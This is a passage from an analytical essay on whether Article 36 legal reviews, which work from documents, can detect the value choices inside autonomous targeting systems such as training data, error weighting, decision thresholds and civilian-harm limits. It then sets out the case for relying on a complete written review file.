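# Can document-based legal review catch the value choices inside autonomous systems?

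## What a weapons review is and what the reviewers read

A weapons review is a state's legal assessment of a new weapon, or of a new way of fighting, before its forces use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions, requires these reviews. The Conventions and the Protocol are part of international humanitarian law, the rules that limit how the parties to an armed conflict may fight and whom they may harm. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but few are known to have a review procedure. The United States and Israel have not joined but review weapons under national policy. The American policy dates from 1974, the same year Sweden set up its review body.

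Autonomous weapons have drawn new attention to this duty. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) uses the US Department of Defense's definition as the standard one, under which an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. This definition covers landmines and missile interceptors that have existed for decades, as well as systems built on machine learning. *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (Goussac and Liivoja, 2026) notes that military AI has no international inspection regime like those for nuclear and chemical weapons. National legal reviews are therefore a state's main way to show that such a system can operate lawfully.

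An autonomous system also contains value choices, which are design decisions that put some people's safety or interests ahead of others', whether or not anyone noticed making them. One example is the confidence level at which a machine treats a person as a target.

### The wording of Article 36

Article 36 applies when a state that has joined the Protocol studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", be prohibited by the Protocol or by any other rule of international law that applies to that state.

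The Protocol's drafters left the key terms undefined, and Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, attributes considerable disagreement among states and scholars to this. Much of the accepted interpretation comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes these rules. It published a commentary on the Protocol in 1987 and a practical handbook, Lawand's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), neither of which binds states.

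Most national definitions describe a *weapon* as a device for injuring people or for damaging or disabling things, but countries draw the boundary differently. An Australian instruction of 2005 includes "targeting devices", while a US Army regulation of 1979 counts only the components of a weapon system that have a direct injuring or damaging effect. The difference matters for software, which may pick the target without itself injuring anyone. Buchan's test is whether the component is an integral element of the weapon. Similarly, the Netherlands and Switzerland hold that reviewers of a missile must consider a targeting sensor if it is a critical part of the missile system.

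A *means* of warfare is equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's capacity to attack. Many decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets while a person makes the final decision, fit this definition. Buchan includes Lavender and Gospel, which the Israeli military has used to identify suspected fighters and buildings in Gaza as possible targets. Software that only maps terrain is not a means of warfare. The distinction matters in the United States, where policy requires reviews only of weapons and weapon systems.

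A *method* of warfare is a way forces plan to fight as a matter of doctrine, such as sending drones in swarms. A commander's choice of tactics on a given day is not a method. The Protocol forbids some methods outright, including the starvation of civilians, as an ICRC factsheet notes.

*New* means new to the state reviewing the weapon. A country that buys a rifle its neighbours have used for thirty years must still review it, and cannot simply adopt the legal opinion of the manufacturer or another government. A weapon also becomes new when a modification changes its function. Buchan would require another review when software that defends a state's own networks gains the ability to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks, but not when engineers make a drone lighter to save fuel. Software that developers update and retrain throughout its service is hard to fit into this scheme, and Goussac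 and Liivoja consider it an open question when an update calls for another review.

The words *in some or all circumstances* mean that reviewers cannot simply label a weapon lawful or unlawful. Poison is unlawful in any use, but most weapons are lawful in some settings and unlawful in others. Lawand gives the example of a weapon with a very wide destructive radius. A force could hardly fire it at military targets among civilians without breaking the law, but might use it lawfully elsewhere.

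According to the ICRC's commentary, a state need only judge the *normal or expected use* of a weapon, a further limit that the article itself does not state. The reason is that people can misuse almost any weapon unlawfully, and no reviewer could foresee every case. A rifle passes review even though a soldier could shoot a civilian with it. The limit is harder to apply to weapons that choose their own targets. Boulanin (2015), in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, points out that the person holding a rifle determines whether its target is lawful, whereas with an automated weapon the answer depends mainly on how the system functions. If such a system mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle while operating as its makers and users intended, nobody has misused it. The error is part of the weapon's expected use, so it falls within the scope of the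 review.

### Three rules on attack

Most of the legal concern about autonomous targeting turns on three rules of humanitarian law.

*Distinction* requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. They may not target civilians, civilian objects or fighters who are out of action through wounds, capture or surrender, and they must direct each attack at a specific military objective. Buchan illustrates the rule with a soldier who fires into dense woodland. The attack is probably indiscriminate if she fires blindly because she heard a rustle, but probably not if she is crossing enemy territory and has intelligence that the enemy plans to attack from those trees.

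*Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target when the expected incidental harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The treaty gives no ratio or number for "excessive".

The rule of *precautions in attack* requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimise civilian harm. This duty applies even when the expected harm is not excessive. It may mean waiting until fewer people are nearby, or using a smaller munition.

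Distinction, proportionality and precautions all depend on the facts of a particular attack, which a lawyer in a defence ministry cannot know years in advance. For this reason the US Department of Defense holds that targeting issues generally do not determine whether a weapon as such is lawful. Lawand says reviewers should ask whether forces will be able to use the weapon lawfully in foreseeable situations. Boulanin goes further where the machine performs the targeting, and would have reviewers examine whether the system can itself comply with the three rules. Reviewers would then have to assess, before the weapon enters service, part of the judgement that the law normally leaves to a commander.

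### The steps of a review

The first step in a weapons review is to decide whether the duty to review applies. In Belgium, anyone running a programme to develop or buy a weapon must notify the head of the defence ministry's legal department, who forwards the case to a review commission unless the device is not a weapon, means or method of warfare. In the Netherlands, the armed service that wants the item requests a review. These details come from the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), which collects nine governments' accounts of their own procedures for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. If officials classify a targeting program as ordinary office software at this first step, the reviewers may never see it.

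Next, the reviewers check whether a treaty the state has joined, or customary law, specifically prohibits or restricts the weapon. Customary law consists of rules that bind states through general practice rather than signature. Existing prohibitions and restrictions cover poison, chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, among others. States are still debating whether to adopt a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, so this step will rarely stop a system because of its autonomy.

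If no specific rule settles the matter, the reviewers turn to the general rules. They ask whether the weapon would by its nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, whether it would strike military targets and civilians without distinction, and whether it would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. For systems with autonomous targeting, they also consider the three rules on attack. Where no rule covers the weapon, Lawand says they should consult the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, known as the Martens Clause.

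The reviewers can then approve the weapon, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as limits on where forces may use it. They can also ask for design changes before approving it. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous weapon that sets its targets on fire. No general ban on incendiary weapons exists, so the reviewers move on to the rule against unnecessary suffering. That rule protects people, not equipment, so Buchan thinks the reviewers should permit attacks on structures and empty vehicles but rule out attacks on personnel.

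Countries differ in how binding the review's decision is. In New Zealand, a weapon that fails review cannot enter service. The Belgian commission only advises the chief of defence, who usually follows its advice. A Swedish authority can appeal to the government against an unfavourable finding. Lawand finds it hard to see how a state could lawfully go ahead with a weapon that its own reviewers have found illegal.

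### The review file

Lawand's guide lists the evidence that reviewers need. It makes the authorities studying, developing or buying the weapon responsible for supplying that evidence, and says a state buying from abroad should obtain all relevant data from the seller before signing the contract. Different people produce each item, as Boulanin and the national accounts in the compendium show.

| Item in the file | What it covers | Who typically produces it |
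|---|---|---|
| Technical description | Design, materials, range, speed, accuracy, means of causing injury or damage | The manufacturer |
| Intended use | Types of target; how and where forces plan to use the weapon | The armed service that wants it |
| Performance and test results | Accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, failure rates, area affected, whether users can confine the effects | The manufacturer, military test teams or an outside institute |
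| Health effects | Size of wounds, likely mortality, lasting physical or psychological harm | Military doctors and other medical experts |
| Environmental effects | Type, extent and duration of damage, and whether anyone can reverse it | Environmental specialists, through the authority requesting the review |

Much of this material takes the form of a specification, the written account of what a system should do, including its requirements, design descriptions and stated limits. Swiss reviews start while officials are still drafting the specifications, and Dutch reviewers take account of the ones that private manufacturers provide. The 2006 guide's list has no separate entry for software or training data. A "full technical description" could be read to include both, but the guide leaves that decision to the people who write the description.

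Reviewers already use test reports as evidence. Lawand recommends that they be able to order any tests they need, and several states have arrangements for ordering tests. The Belgian commission may run its own trials and has used studies in which the Royal Military Academy fired non-lethal projectiles at stand-ins for the human body. The Dutch commission can ask the manufacturer, the armed forces or a scientific institute to run tests. In Germany the file must state the weapon's actual effects, its reliability and any risks that remain when forces use it as intended.

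Even so, someone other than the reviewers usually runs the tests. The Swedish reviewers rely on documents from the authority that requested the review, which is also responsible for ensuring proper testing. The reviewers can ask for more when results look unscientific or hard to interpret. Dutch reviewers do not usually treat reliability as part of the legal review, because the procurement process examines it separately. The US Department of Defense tests new weapons as prudent military practice, and generally not because it believes international law requires it. Weapons review is "document-based" in the sense that lawyers judge from papers other people wrote, including test reports, and seldom examine the system themselves.

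### Code and learned weights

What reviewers can learn from those documents depends on how the system came to behave as it does. A landmine is the simplest case and needs no software. It explodes when a set weight presses on it, and an engineer can state that weight in one line of the specification.

*Coded behaviour* follows rules that programmers wrote and that a competent reader can find in the source code. But Boulanin notes that complex weapon software can run to millions of lines, which makes it extremely difficult for the expert in charge of a legal review to assess every function after development. Some programs are so long that a dedicated team of engineers has to test them during development.

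*Learned behaviour* is behaviour that a model acquired from training data. Developers choose the data and the training method, but the resulting behaviour is encoded in numerical weights that nobody can read as rules. A test report may show that the model separates combatants from civilians very well, even if its developers cannot explain why. Buchan worries that such results could be due more to luck than to sound design. A model can also keep changing after approval, which is called in-service learning. Lundgren and Wood think that systems able to alter their own programs in real time almost certainly cannot undergo the testing required to field them lawfully.

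The question is whether lawyers working from such a file can find the value choices inside an autonomous system. Some would rely on the written file because they think a full specification, read with test reports, gives reviewers enough information to judge the system and restrict its use. Others would put behavioural testing first because they think reviewers must see what the system does in chosen or realistic cases, and must look again whenever it changes. Goussac and Liivoja supply much of the argument for a third view, that review only applies existing law and so cannot settle value choices on which states have not yet agreed a standard.

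## Where value choices sit in a targeting system

Which of these views is right depends partly on where a system's value choices are. A hypothetical drone circles above a stretch of road, examines vehicles with a camera and a radar, and dives on those that its recognition model classes as military. An operator watches on a screen and can call off an attack. If she does nothing, the attack goes ahead, so the drone is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. The developers trained the recognition model on labelled images, and it gives each vehicle a score between 0 and 1, meant to be the probability that the vehicle is a valid target.

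Seven choices made between the first design meeting and firing affect who bears the risk when the drone makes a mistake. Few weapon specifications are public, so the last column of the table is an estimate based on the evidence Lawand's guide lists for reviewers to collect and on how developers of vehicle-recognition models describe their own work.

| Layer | What the choice settles | In the specification? |
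|---|---|---|
| What counts as a target | Which vehicles the drone may attack, and which civilian vehicles it can tell apart from them | States the target types, often omits the civilian ones |
| Labels and samples | Whose vehicles and surroundings appear in the training images | Implies it at most, through the size or origin of the dataset |
| Error weighting in training | How heavily a false positive counts against a false negative | Omits it |
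| Decision threshold | How probable a valid target must be before the drone fires | Sometimes states it, more often implies it through required error rates |
| Default under doubt | What the drone does when it cannot tell | States it for faults and lost communications, omits it for unfamiliar objects |
| Limit on civilian harm | How many bystanders an attack may endanger | Usually omits it and leaves it to the commander |
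| Time to object | Whether the operator can stop a mistake | Implies it through the drone's speed and the delay on its video link |

### What counts as a target

An autonomous weapon attacks whatever matches its *target profile*, a description of the target in terms that sensors and software can recognise. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that the people who configure such a weapon will not necessarily know which targets it will strike, or where and when. They have to define the profile in advance, based on assumptions about what the weapon will encounter.

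Humanitarian law treats some objects, such as military bases, as military by nature. Others, such as a school that an army has turned into a headquarters, become military only through their location, purpose or use. The states and experts whom Boulanin and colleagues consulted thought that a weapon could rely more on technical indicators for objects that are military by nature. A tank is recognizable wherever it stands, but a pickup truck carrying ammunition looks much like one carrying vegetables. Including pickups in the drone's target profile puts civilian drivers at risk, while leaving them out shifts the risk to the soldiers the enemy will fire the ammunition at. A specification usually states this choice because the armed service buying the drone has to say what it wants to destroy.

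The list of categories inside the recognition model is easier to overlook. MSTAR, the best-known public set of military radar images, has ten target classes. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) lists a truck and a bulldozer among them, alongside tanks and armoured personnel carriers, although civilians drive trucks and bulldozers too. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of how to detect tampering with training data, uses its own dataset with the categories civilian car, military truck and military tank. It has no category for civilian trucks, so a model trained only on it could not label one correctly. The model could label the truck as a car or as a military vehicle, or miss it altogether.

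*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) puts civilian and military vehicles in a single "vehicle" category, including ambulances and fire engines from one civilian dataset. The team, from the Dutch research organisation TNO and several European institutes and defence firms, wanted to compare models trained on civilian images, and the single category served that purpose. If developers tested a weapon the same way, it could score perfectly without distinguishing an ambulance from a tank.

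Judging by their makers' descriptions, none of these datasets is part of a fielded weapon. They show how common such simplifications are in the research that weapon developers draw on. If a specification lists "military truck" as a target type, reviewers cannot tell from it whether the model has any category for civilian trucks.

### Labels and samples

Somebody has to label each training image, and the label may not show that they made a judgement. For example, a person who sees an unmarked green lorry has to call it military or civilian, and the model is trained on that guess as if it were a fact.

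Somebody also decides which images to collect. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) uses drone videos from Telegram, X and YouTube, chosen for scenes that closely resembled real combat. Such footage suits a test of whether software can follow military vehicles, but it probably contains little ordinary traffic, so a targeting model trained on it would have few examples of the vehicles it must spare. Liezenga and colleagues trained their models further on civilian drone footage and left out its labels for two- and three-wheeled vehicles. In a country where families travel by motorcycle or motor rickshaw, the same choice in a weapon would leave much of the civilian traffic out of the model's training.

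A model can also learn to recognise the wrong thing because of how its training data were sampled. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a modern network on the MSTAR radar images, where it identified 99.1% of test vehicles correctly. Shaya then trained and tested it on the same images with the central part blanked out, so only a thin frame of ground remained. The network still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, trace this fault to the constrained conditions in which the military collected the images. The ground around each type of vehicle had its own texture, which was much the same in the training and test images.

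The same thing happened with a newer dataset of forty civilian vehicle types. Shaya's network scored 96.8% on unseen images from the places where it had trained, but 22.8% on images from new places. Hiding the background raised the second score to 30.8%, which means the surroundings had caused some of the network's errors. If the imagined drone had learned this way, a farmer's lorry could be in danger because of the field it was parked in.

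A specification may give the number of training images and their source, but it rarely lists what is missing from them. In these experiments, the developers could not have learned of the fault from the accuracy figure.

### How errors count in training

During training, software compares the model's answers with the labels and adjusts the weights to reduce a total penalty. In the simplest arrangement, mistaking a civilian lorry for a target adds as much to the penalty as missing a tank. *Predict then optimize or predict and optimize* sets out several points at which developers who think one error is worse than the other can change this. They can repeat, weight or relabel examples before training, change the penalty itself during training, or move the decision threshold afterwards.

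Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, showed that weighting the training examples can have the same effect as changing the threshold. Standard learning methods aim at accuracy, which in a two-way choice amounts to a threshold of 0.5. To get the effect of a different threshold *t*, developers multiply the weight of the negative examples, here the civilian vehicles, by *t*/(1 − *t*). For a threshold of 0.9, the factor is nine. In theory, a drone trained with civilian vehicles weighted ninefold that fired above 0.5 would make the same decisions as one trained with equal weights that fired above 0.9.

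Real learning methods follow this rule only roughly. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* cites an experiment by Maloof in which changing the mix of examples gave almost the same results as moving the threshold. But Elkan argued that changing the mix has little effect on two common families of methods, and recommended training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards.

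Two drones with the same threshold in their specifications can treat civilians quite differently. The weighting is set in the training software, and no part or performance figure of the finished weapon corresponds to it. Specifications therefore tend to omit it unless someone asks for the training records.

### The decision threshold

The system decides to fire when the model's score reaches the threshold. Raising the threshold spares more civilian vehicles but lets more military ones escape. Elkan's paper gives a general rule for setting a threshold based on how bad each of the two errors is.

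Let *p* be the probability that a vehicle is a valid target, *C* the cost of a wrongful strike and *M* the cost of a missed target. Assume for the moment that correct decisions cost nothing. If the drone fires, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. If it holds fire, it is wrong with probability *p*, and the expected cost is *pM*. Firing is the cheaper option when

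(1 − *p*)*C* < *pM*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *C* < *p*(*C* + *M*), so the drone should fire only when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*)

The threshold depends only on how bad a wrongful strike is relative to a missed target, so anyone who knows the threshold can calculate that ratio. A threshold of 0.9 implies that a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, because 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. At 0.99 the ratio is ninety-nine to one, and at 0.5 it is one to one. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper on errors in automated decisions, calls thresholds value-laden for this reason. An engineer may pick 0.9 because it performed well in trials, without considering the ratio, but the drone's decisions will still weight a wrongful strike nine times as heavily as a missed target.

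The weight a targeting system gives to a wrongful strike covers both the wasted munition and the people killed, so it does not show what the designers valued. A high threshold for striking may reflect expensive missiles more than concern for civilians.

A correct strike can also do harm, such as injuring bystanders. Elkan's general rule accounts for this harm, *H*, by setting the threshold at *C*/(*C* + *M* − *H*). If a wrongful strike is weighted 9, a missed target 1 and a correct strike 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.9 to about 0.95.

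All of this assumes that the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that of all the vehicles scored 0.9, nine in ten really are valid targets. Many models are overconfident. If only seven in ten vehicles scored 0.9 are valid targets, the drone will fire at a vehicle that has a 70% chance of being a valid target. That treats a wrongful strike as little more than twice as bad as a missed target, even though the threshold in the specification is still 0.9. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide to the free and widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, attaches similar conditions to Elkan's rule. It says the cost ratio can set the threshold directly only if the model is calibrated and the dataset is representative and large enough.

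### Error rates and the number of targets

Specifications often express the threshold indirectly, as error rates the weapon must meet. Suppose the drone's detector must find 95% of targets and wrongly flag no more than 1% of civilian objects, and it exactly meets both requirements. The share of its flags that are wrong still depends on the ratio of civilian objects to targets on the road.

| Objects in the area | Targets flagged | Civilian objects flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
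|---|---|---|---|
| 500 targets, 500 civilian objects | 475 | 5 | About 1% |
| 20 targets, 980 civilian objects | 19 | About 10 | About a third |
| No targets, 1,000 civilian objects | 0 | 10 | All |

The detector is the same in every row and always meets its specification. With 500 targets among 1,000 objects, a commander could reasonably trust a flag. With 20 targets, about ten of the 29 flagged objects are civilian. The proportion of real targets among the objects is the *base rate*, and it depends on where and when a force uses the drone. Reviewers can learn little about the danger to civilians from the error rates unless the file also gives the base rate that the force expects.

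A change in the base rate also alters what a score means. Suppose the developers calibrated the scores on equal numbers of targets and civilian objects, and found nine targets for every civilian object at a score of 0.9. Now the drone moves to the area with 20 targets and 980 civilian objects. Elkan's formula for a new base rate multiplies the old odds of nine to one by 20/980, which gives odds of about 0.18 to one, or a probability of about 16% that an object with that score is a target. This assumes that the vehicles look the same as before and only the mix has changed.

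A drone that still fires at 0.9 will therefore attack vehicles that have less than a one-in-five chance of being valid targets. Its threshold now implies that a wrongful strike is less than a fifth as bad as a missed target, although nobody has altered the software. To keep the original weighting, in which a wrongful strike is as bad as nine missed targets, the designers would have to raise the threshold to about 0.998.

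### The default under doubt

A threshold handles uncertainty only when the model's score reflects it, so it does not help when the model gives a high score to something unlike anything in its training data. A recognition model that has to choose from a fixed list of vehicle types will assign an unfamiliar vehicle to one of them, unless the developers add a "none of these" option.

One of Shaya's experiments shows how this can happen. Radar images of a vehicle change with the angle from which the sensor looks down. Shaya trained the network on images of most vehicle types from the test angle, but left out that angle for a few types. At the largest gap in angle, the network recognised those few types only 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when it had no images of any type from the test angle. It misclassified most of the others as types it had seen from that angle. A drone trained on good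 images of enemy vehicles and patchy images of local civilian ones could similarly mistake civilian vehicles for enemy ones.

The law's own default is that an attacker must presume a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Boulanin and colleagues report that some states and experts think this presumption requires a judgement of context that would be difficult to program in advance. Designers must still give the drone some default. In a 2019 list of questions for legal reviewers on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Dustin Lewis warns against "normative inversion", in which software treats everyone as open to attack until something shows otherwise. A drone would do this if its designers had it attack every vehicle in an area except those it could positively identify as civilian.

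*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) gives an example of the opposite default. A drone normally confirms a target through its own camera, a human operator and outside intelligence. If it loses communications, the camera alone may not justify an attack, and the drone may have to withdraw. A specification is likely to cover this case, because engineers plan for broken links. But the software processes an unfamiliar vehicle with a high score like any other target, so there is no fault for the specification to cover.

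### Civilian harm and the time to object

Even when the drone correctly identifies a military lorry, people may be standing next to it, and someone must judge whether the attack would be proportionate. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, report that developers rarely build safeguards for this assessment into military AI, and doubt that it is technically possible.

States disagree about whether anyone should try to program the proportionality judgement into a system. According to Boulanin and colleagues, some think programmers could in principle express this legal judgement as target profiles and rules for when force is allowed, at least in simple settings. Others think "excessive" harm has no meaning apart from the circumstances of an attack, so the user must judge proportionality before launch.

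Designers determine how much risk bystanders bear whether they build a limit into the drone or leave the decision to the commander. If they make the drone abort when it detects more than two people within thirty metres of a vehicle, a parked supply lorry counts as much as a rocket launcher about to fire at a town. If they install no limit, the commander's judgement at launch has to cover every attack during the flight, including attacks on roads that were empty when the drone took off. Specifications mostly leave the matter to the commander, but they give the area the explosion affects, from which reviewers can work out who would be at risk.

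An automatic limit also protects only the people whom the sensors detect. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, published in August 2025, gives the example of a system that fails to detect people in wheelchairs because its training images contained none. Another system might estimate how many civilians are present from phone activity and undercount those with little phone or internet access. The share of people with disabilities can also rise from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during a conflict, so a model trained on pre-war data may become less reliable at finding the people it should protect.

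The operator is the last safeguard, and her usefulness depends on how much time she has. If the drone strikes eight seconds after it recognises a target and the video reaches her two seconds late, she has six seconds to notice an error and react. She may have less if she is watching four drones at once. Her usefulness also depends on what happens when she does nothing. The imagined drone attacks unless she objects, whereas a decision-support system waits until she approves.

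Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, warn that the speed of these systems leaves users little or no time to spot a biased result. In their longer report for SIPRI, they add that checks under such pressure can turn into "rubber stamping", and that people tend to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. According to the specification, an operator may be able to abort any attack, but reviewers would have to combine the drone's speed, the delay on its video link and the number of drones per operator to find out whether she realistically could.

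### Choices without a line of code

The drone's recognition is learned, so reviewers cannot look up the rule that separates an army lorry from a civilian one and ask why it is there. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Benchmarks* that nobody can test such a model on every possible image, so developers judge it mainly by how it performs on a limited set of test images.

In the imagined drone, a programmer can point to the ordinary settings that control the threshold, the response to a lost link and the abort procedure. But what a civilian lorry has to look like to be safe depends on millions of weights taken together, and two models that pass the same tests can differ on it in cases the tests don't cover.

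Developers make some of these choices without knowing it, so interviewing them would not reveal the choices. By default, scikit-learn sets the threshold for a two-way decision at a probability of 0.5. A developer who left that setting alone in a weapon would have treated a wrongful strike and a missed target as equally bad, without having considered the question. A team that trains a model on nine pictures of military vehicles for every civilian one makes it more likely to classify a vehicle as a target, although the team may simply have used the pictures it could find.

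Bias in training data is the most widely discussed example. SIPRI uses "bias" to mean that a system unintentionally favours or disfavours certain people in a systemic and unfair way. Some bias comes from society, for example when news coverage supplies more pictures of dark-skinned terrorists than of white-skinned ones. Developers can add more when they label data and choose *proxies*, measurable signs that stand in for something the system cannot observe directly. Bias can also develop during use, when the population or the fighting changes and no longer matches the training data.

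Bruun and Bo describe how proxies can fail. A system might treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status where migrant workers commonly use them, or class groups of armed men as targets where men carry rifles to hunt or celebrate. Proxies for objects have the same weakness. Participants in a SIPRI workshop discussed weapons that recognise arms depots and command posts by their shape, layout and building materials, and warned that designers could overlook regional differences in how people build. The vehicle drone would run a similar risk in a region where farmers drive surplus army lorries. A model can also rely on correlations in its data that its designers never intended, so even a careful list of approved proxies may be incomplete.

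Whether such an error breaks the law depends largely on whether someone should have foreseen it. SIPRI argues that selecting data carelessly, such as by relying only on Western news footage, could violate the duty to take precautions even if nobody intended harm. Experts disagree about how specific a target profile must be, and some think the law leaves the parties to a conflict broad discretion.

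SIPRI recommends that weapons reviews examine whether the training data represent the place where a force will use the system, and test how the system performs for different groups of people. That would bring some hidden choices into the review file, but reviewers need access to the data. Companies often treat training data as a trade secret, and many military systems build on general-purpose models from private firms. Alblas and colleagues note that the buyer of another developer's model may know little about the data behind it. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but SIPRI could not establish how many states take that position.

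## The case for relying on the written file

Supporters of relying on the written file argue that a complete file, read by competent lawyers with technical advisers, gives a state enough information to judge an autonomous weapon, and that gaps in the file should count against the weapon. Much of their case depends on the reviewer's power to refuse approval until the developer supplies missing material, such as the system's training data.

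Hardly anyone argues that lawyers should only read documents. Lawand wants them to be able to order tests. Buchan thinks they don't need to be technologists, but must understand how developers trained a system and what its tests found, and so will have to work closely with experts.

Existing practice relies on documents more heavily than these authors do. In Switzerland, for example, the manufacturer supplies the documentation, and the state runs its own tests only if necessary, according to the compendium by Boulanin and Verbruggen. The Swiss were describing their procedure for weapons in general and did not argue that documents are enough to review an autonomous weapon, but a reviewer who followed the same procedure for one would be assuming that they are.

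### Responsibility on paper

A written review connects a legal conclusion to the evidence behind it and to the people who accepted that evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) describes the process. Military lawyers require all relevant documents, including results from live firing and computer modelling, as soon as they are available, and list them in footnotes to their advice. The procurement team reads the draft and confirms that the lawyer has understood the system correctly and completely. Two lawyers then sign the final version.

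If a drone approved in this way later struck a civilian lorry, an investigator could learn from the footnotes whether the reviewers had received its decision threshold. If they had, the two lawyers who signed would have to explain why they accepted it. Otherwise, the procurement team would have to explain why it was missing.

The British lawyers also record each decision not to review something, such as a new tactical radio. These records offer some protection against officials wrongly treating targeting software as outside the scope of Article 36. The ministry lists software for processing target data among the items that need review.

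Other people can challenge a written conclusion, at least inside government. When the Belgian commission cannot agree, its advice to the chief of defence sets out the different opinions. Outsiders have fewer opportunities. Anyone may ask for the Swedish reviewers' unclassified decisions. Lawand reported in 2006 that the public could obtain most American reviews under freedom of information law, but the US Department of Defense later told Boulanin and Verbruggen that its review records were classified.

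### Getting the numbers from developers

Many of the value choices in a targeting system are settings or instructions that somebody could write down. Developers can state the decision threshold, the weight they gave to each kind of error in training, the model's full list of categories and the drone's response to an object it cannot identify. They can also hand over the instructions they gave to the image labellers.

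Reviewers in several countries already have the authority to request more information or tests. A 1979 US Army regulation, which Lawand cites, requires a weapon's developer to provide specific additional information and conduct experiments when the Army's senior lawyer requests them. The Dutch commission can set the requirements for tests that the manufacturer carries out. Neither rule mentions thresholds or training weights, so a reviewer would have to know to request them.

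Once a threshold is in the file, a technical adviser can use it to tell the lawyer how much more heavily the system weights a wrongful strike than a missed target. The lawyer can then ask who chose that ratio and why. She could not get the ratio from a test report showing that the drone hit 95% of its targets.

Developers also have a commercial reason to cooperate. Pump Court Chambers, a London barristers' chambers that advertises advice to arms makers, recommends building systems that record what they do and why. Its post *The Weapon That Changes After You Field It* argues that a state can review such a system quickly, but must start from scratch or decline to buy if offered a black box.

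Under some countries' rules, a missing answer is already a reason not to buy a weapon. Swiss officials cannot make a final decision to procure one without positive confirmation that it complies with international law. Lawand reads Article 36 in a similar way, and considers it difficult to justify acquiring a weapon without a favourable finding. On that reading, reviewers can stop the purchase of a drone without proving it unlawful, by declining to make a favourable finding while the threshold or the training records are missing.

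### Conditions for commanders

A review that raises doubts about a weapon can lead to restrictions on its use instead of rejection. Lawand says such restrictions should go into the weapon's standard operating procedures or the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. The Dutch commission has approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions, and its conditions bind the entire armed forces. An American reviewer acting alone generally cannot impose restrictions, but can advise on training, doctrine and rules of engagement.

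Buchan treats this guidance as central to the purpose of review, calling review a "dyadic process" that can help commanders understand how to use complex technology lawfully. Reviewers know what the tests found, so they can tell commanders, who know the battlefield, when a weapon makes the rules on attack harder to follow.

Buchan's example is an unmanned ground vehicle that carries a machine gun and selects and attacks targets using pre-programmed criteria. Tests show that it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately when it moves slowly over stable terrain in good weather. It is far less accurate at high speed, on unstable terrain and in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist so that they deploy the vehicle only in conditions where it can comply with the rule of distinction. To use the checklist, a commander has to know the terrain, the forecast and the vehicle's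 speed, but does not have to understand the recognition software.

The same approach applies to software that does not fire weapons. Where's Daddy?, a system the Israeli military has used in Gaza, tracks people designated as targets to their homes, so its intended use puts families and neighbours at risk. Buchan would have reviewers warn commanders of that risk, require a careful assessment of civilian harm before each attack, and remind commanders to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a more precise munition. Buchan does not think Article 36 requires an ethical review, but legal conditions like these would still affect the danger to bystanders.

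A complete file can even support a numerical condition. Take the drone detector that finds 95% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of civilian objects, and suppose the reviewers will accept at most one wrong flag in ten. Wrong flags must then be no more than a ninth of correct ones. If *b* is the share of objects on the road that are targets, the condition is

0.01(1 − *b*) ≤ 0.95*b* / 9

which gives *b* ≥ 0.087, or about 87 targets in every 1,000 objects. The reviewers could forbid launches wherever intelligence suggests a lower share. That would rule out the road with only 20 targets among 1,000 objects. They could work all this out at a desk, from two error rates and an estimate of traffic.

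### The precedent of cyber weapons

Lawyers have some experience of judging software from its description, because several states review cyber weapons. A 2011 US Air Force instruction covers both cyber capabilities and conventional weapons. Reviewers receive a general description of the capability, a statement of its intended use and the effects that its developers reasonably anticipate, including the results of all tests, computer modelling and laboratory studies. A federal statute, reproduced by FindLaw, also requires the secretary of defense to send the aggregated results of cyber weapons reviews to the congressional defence committees every quarter.

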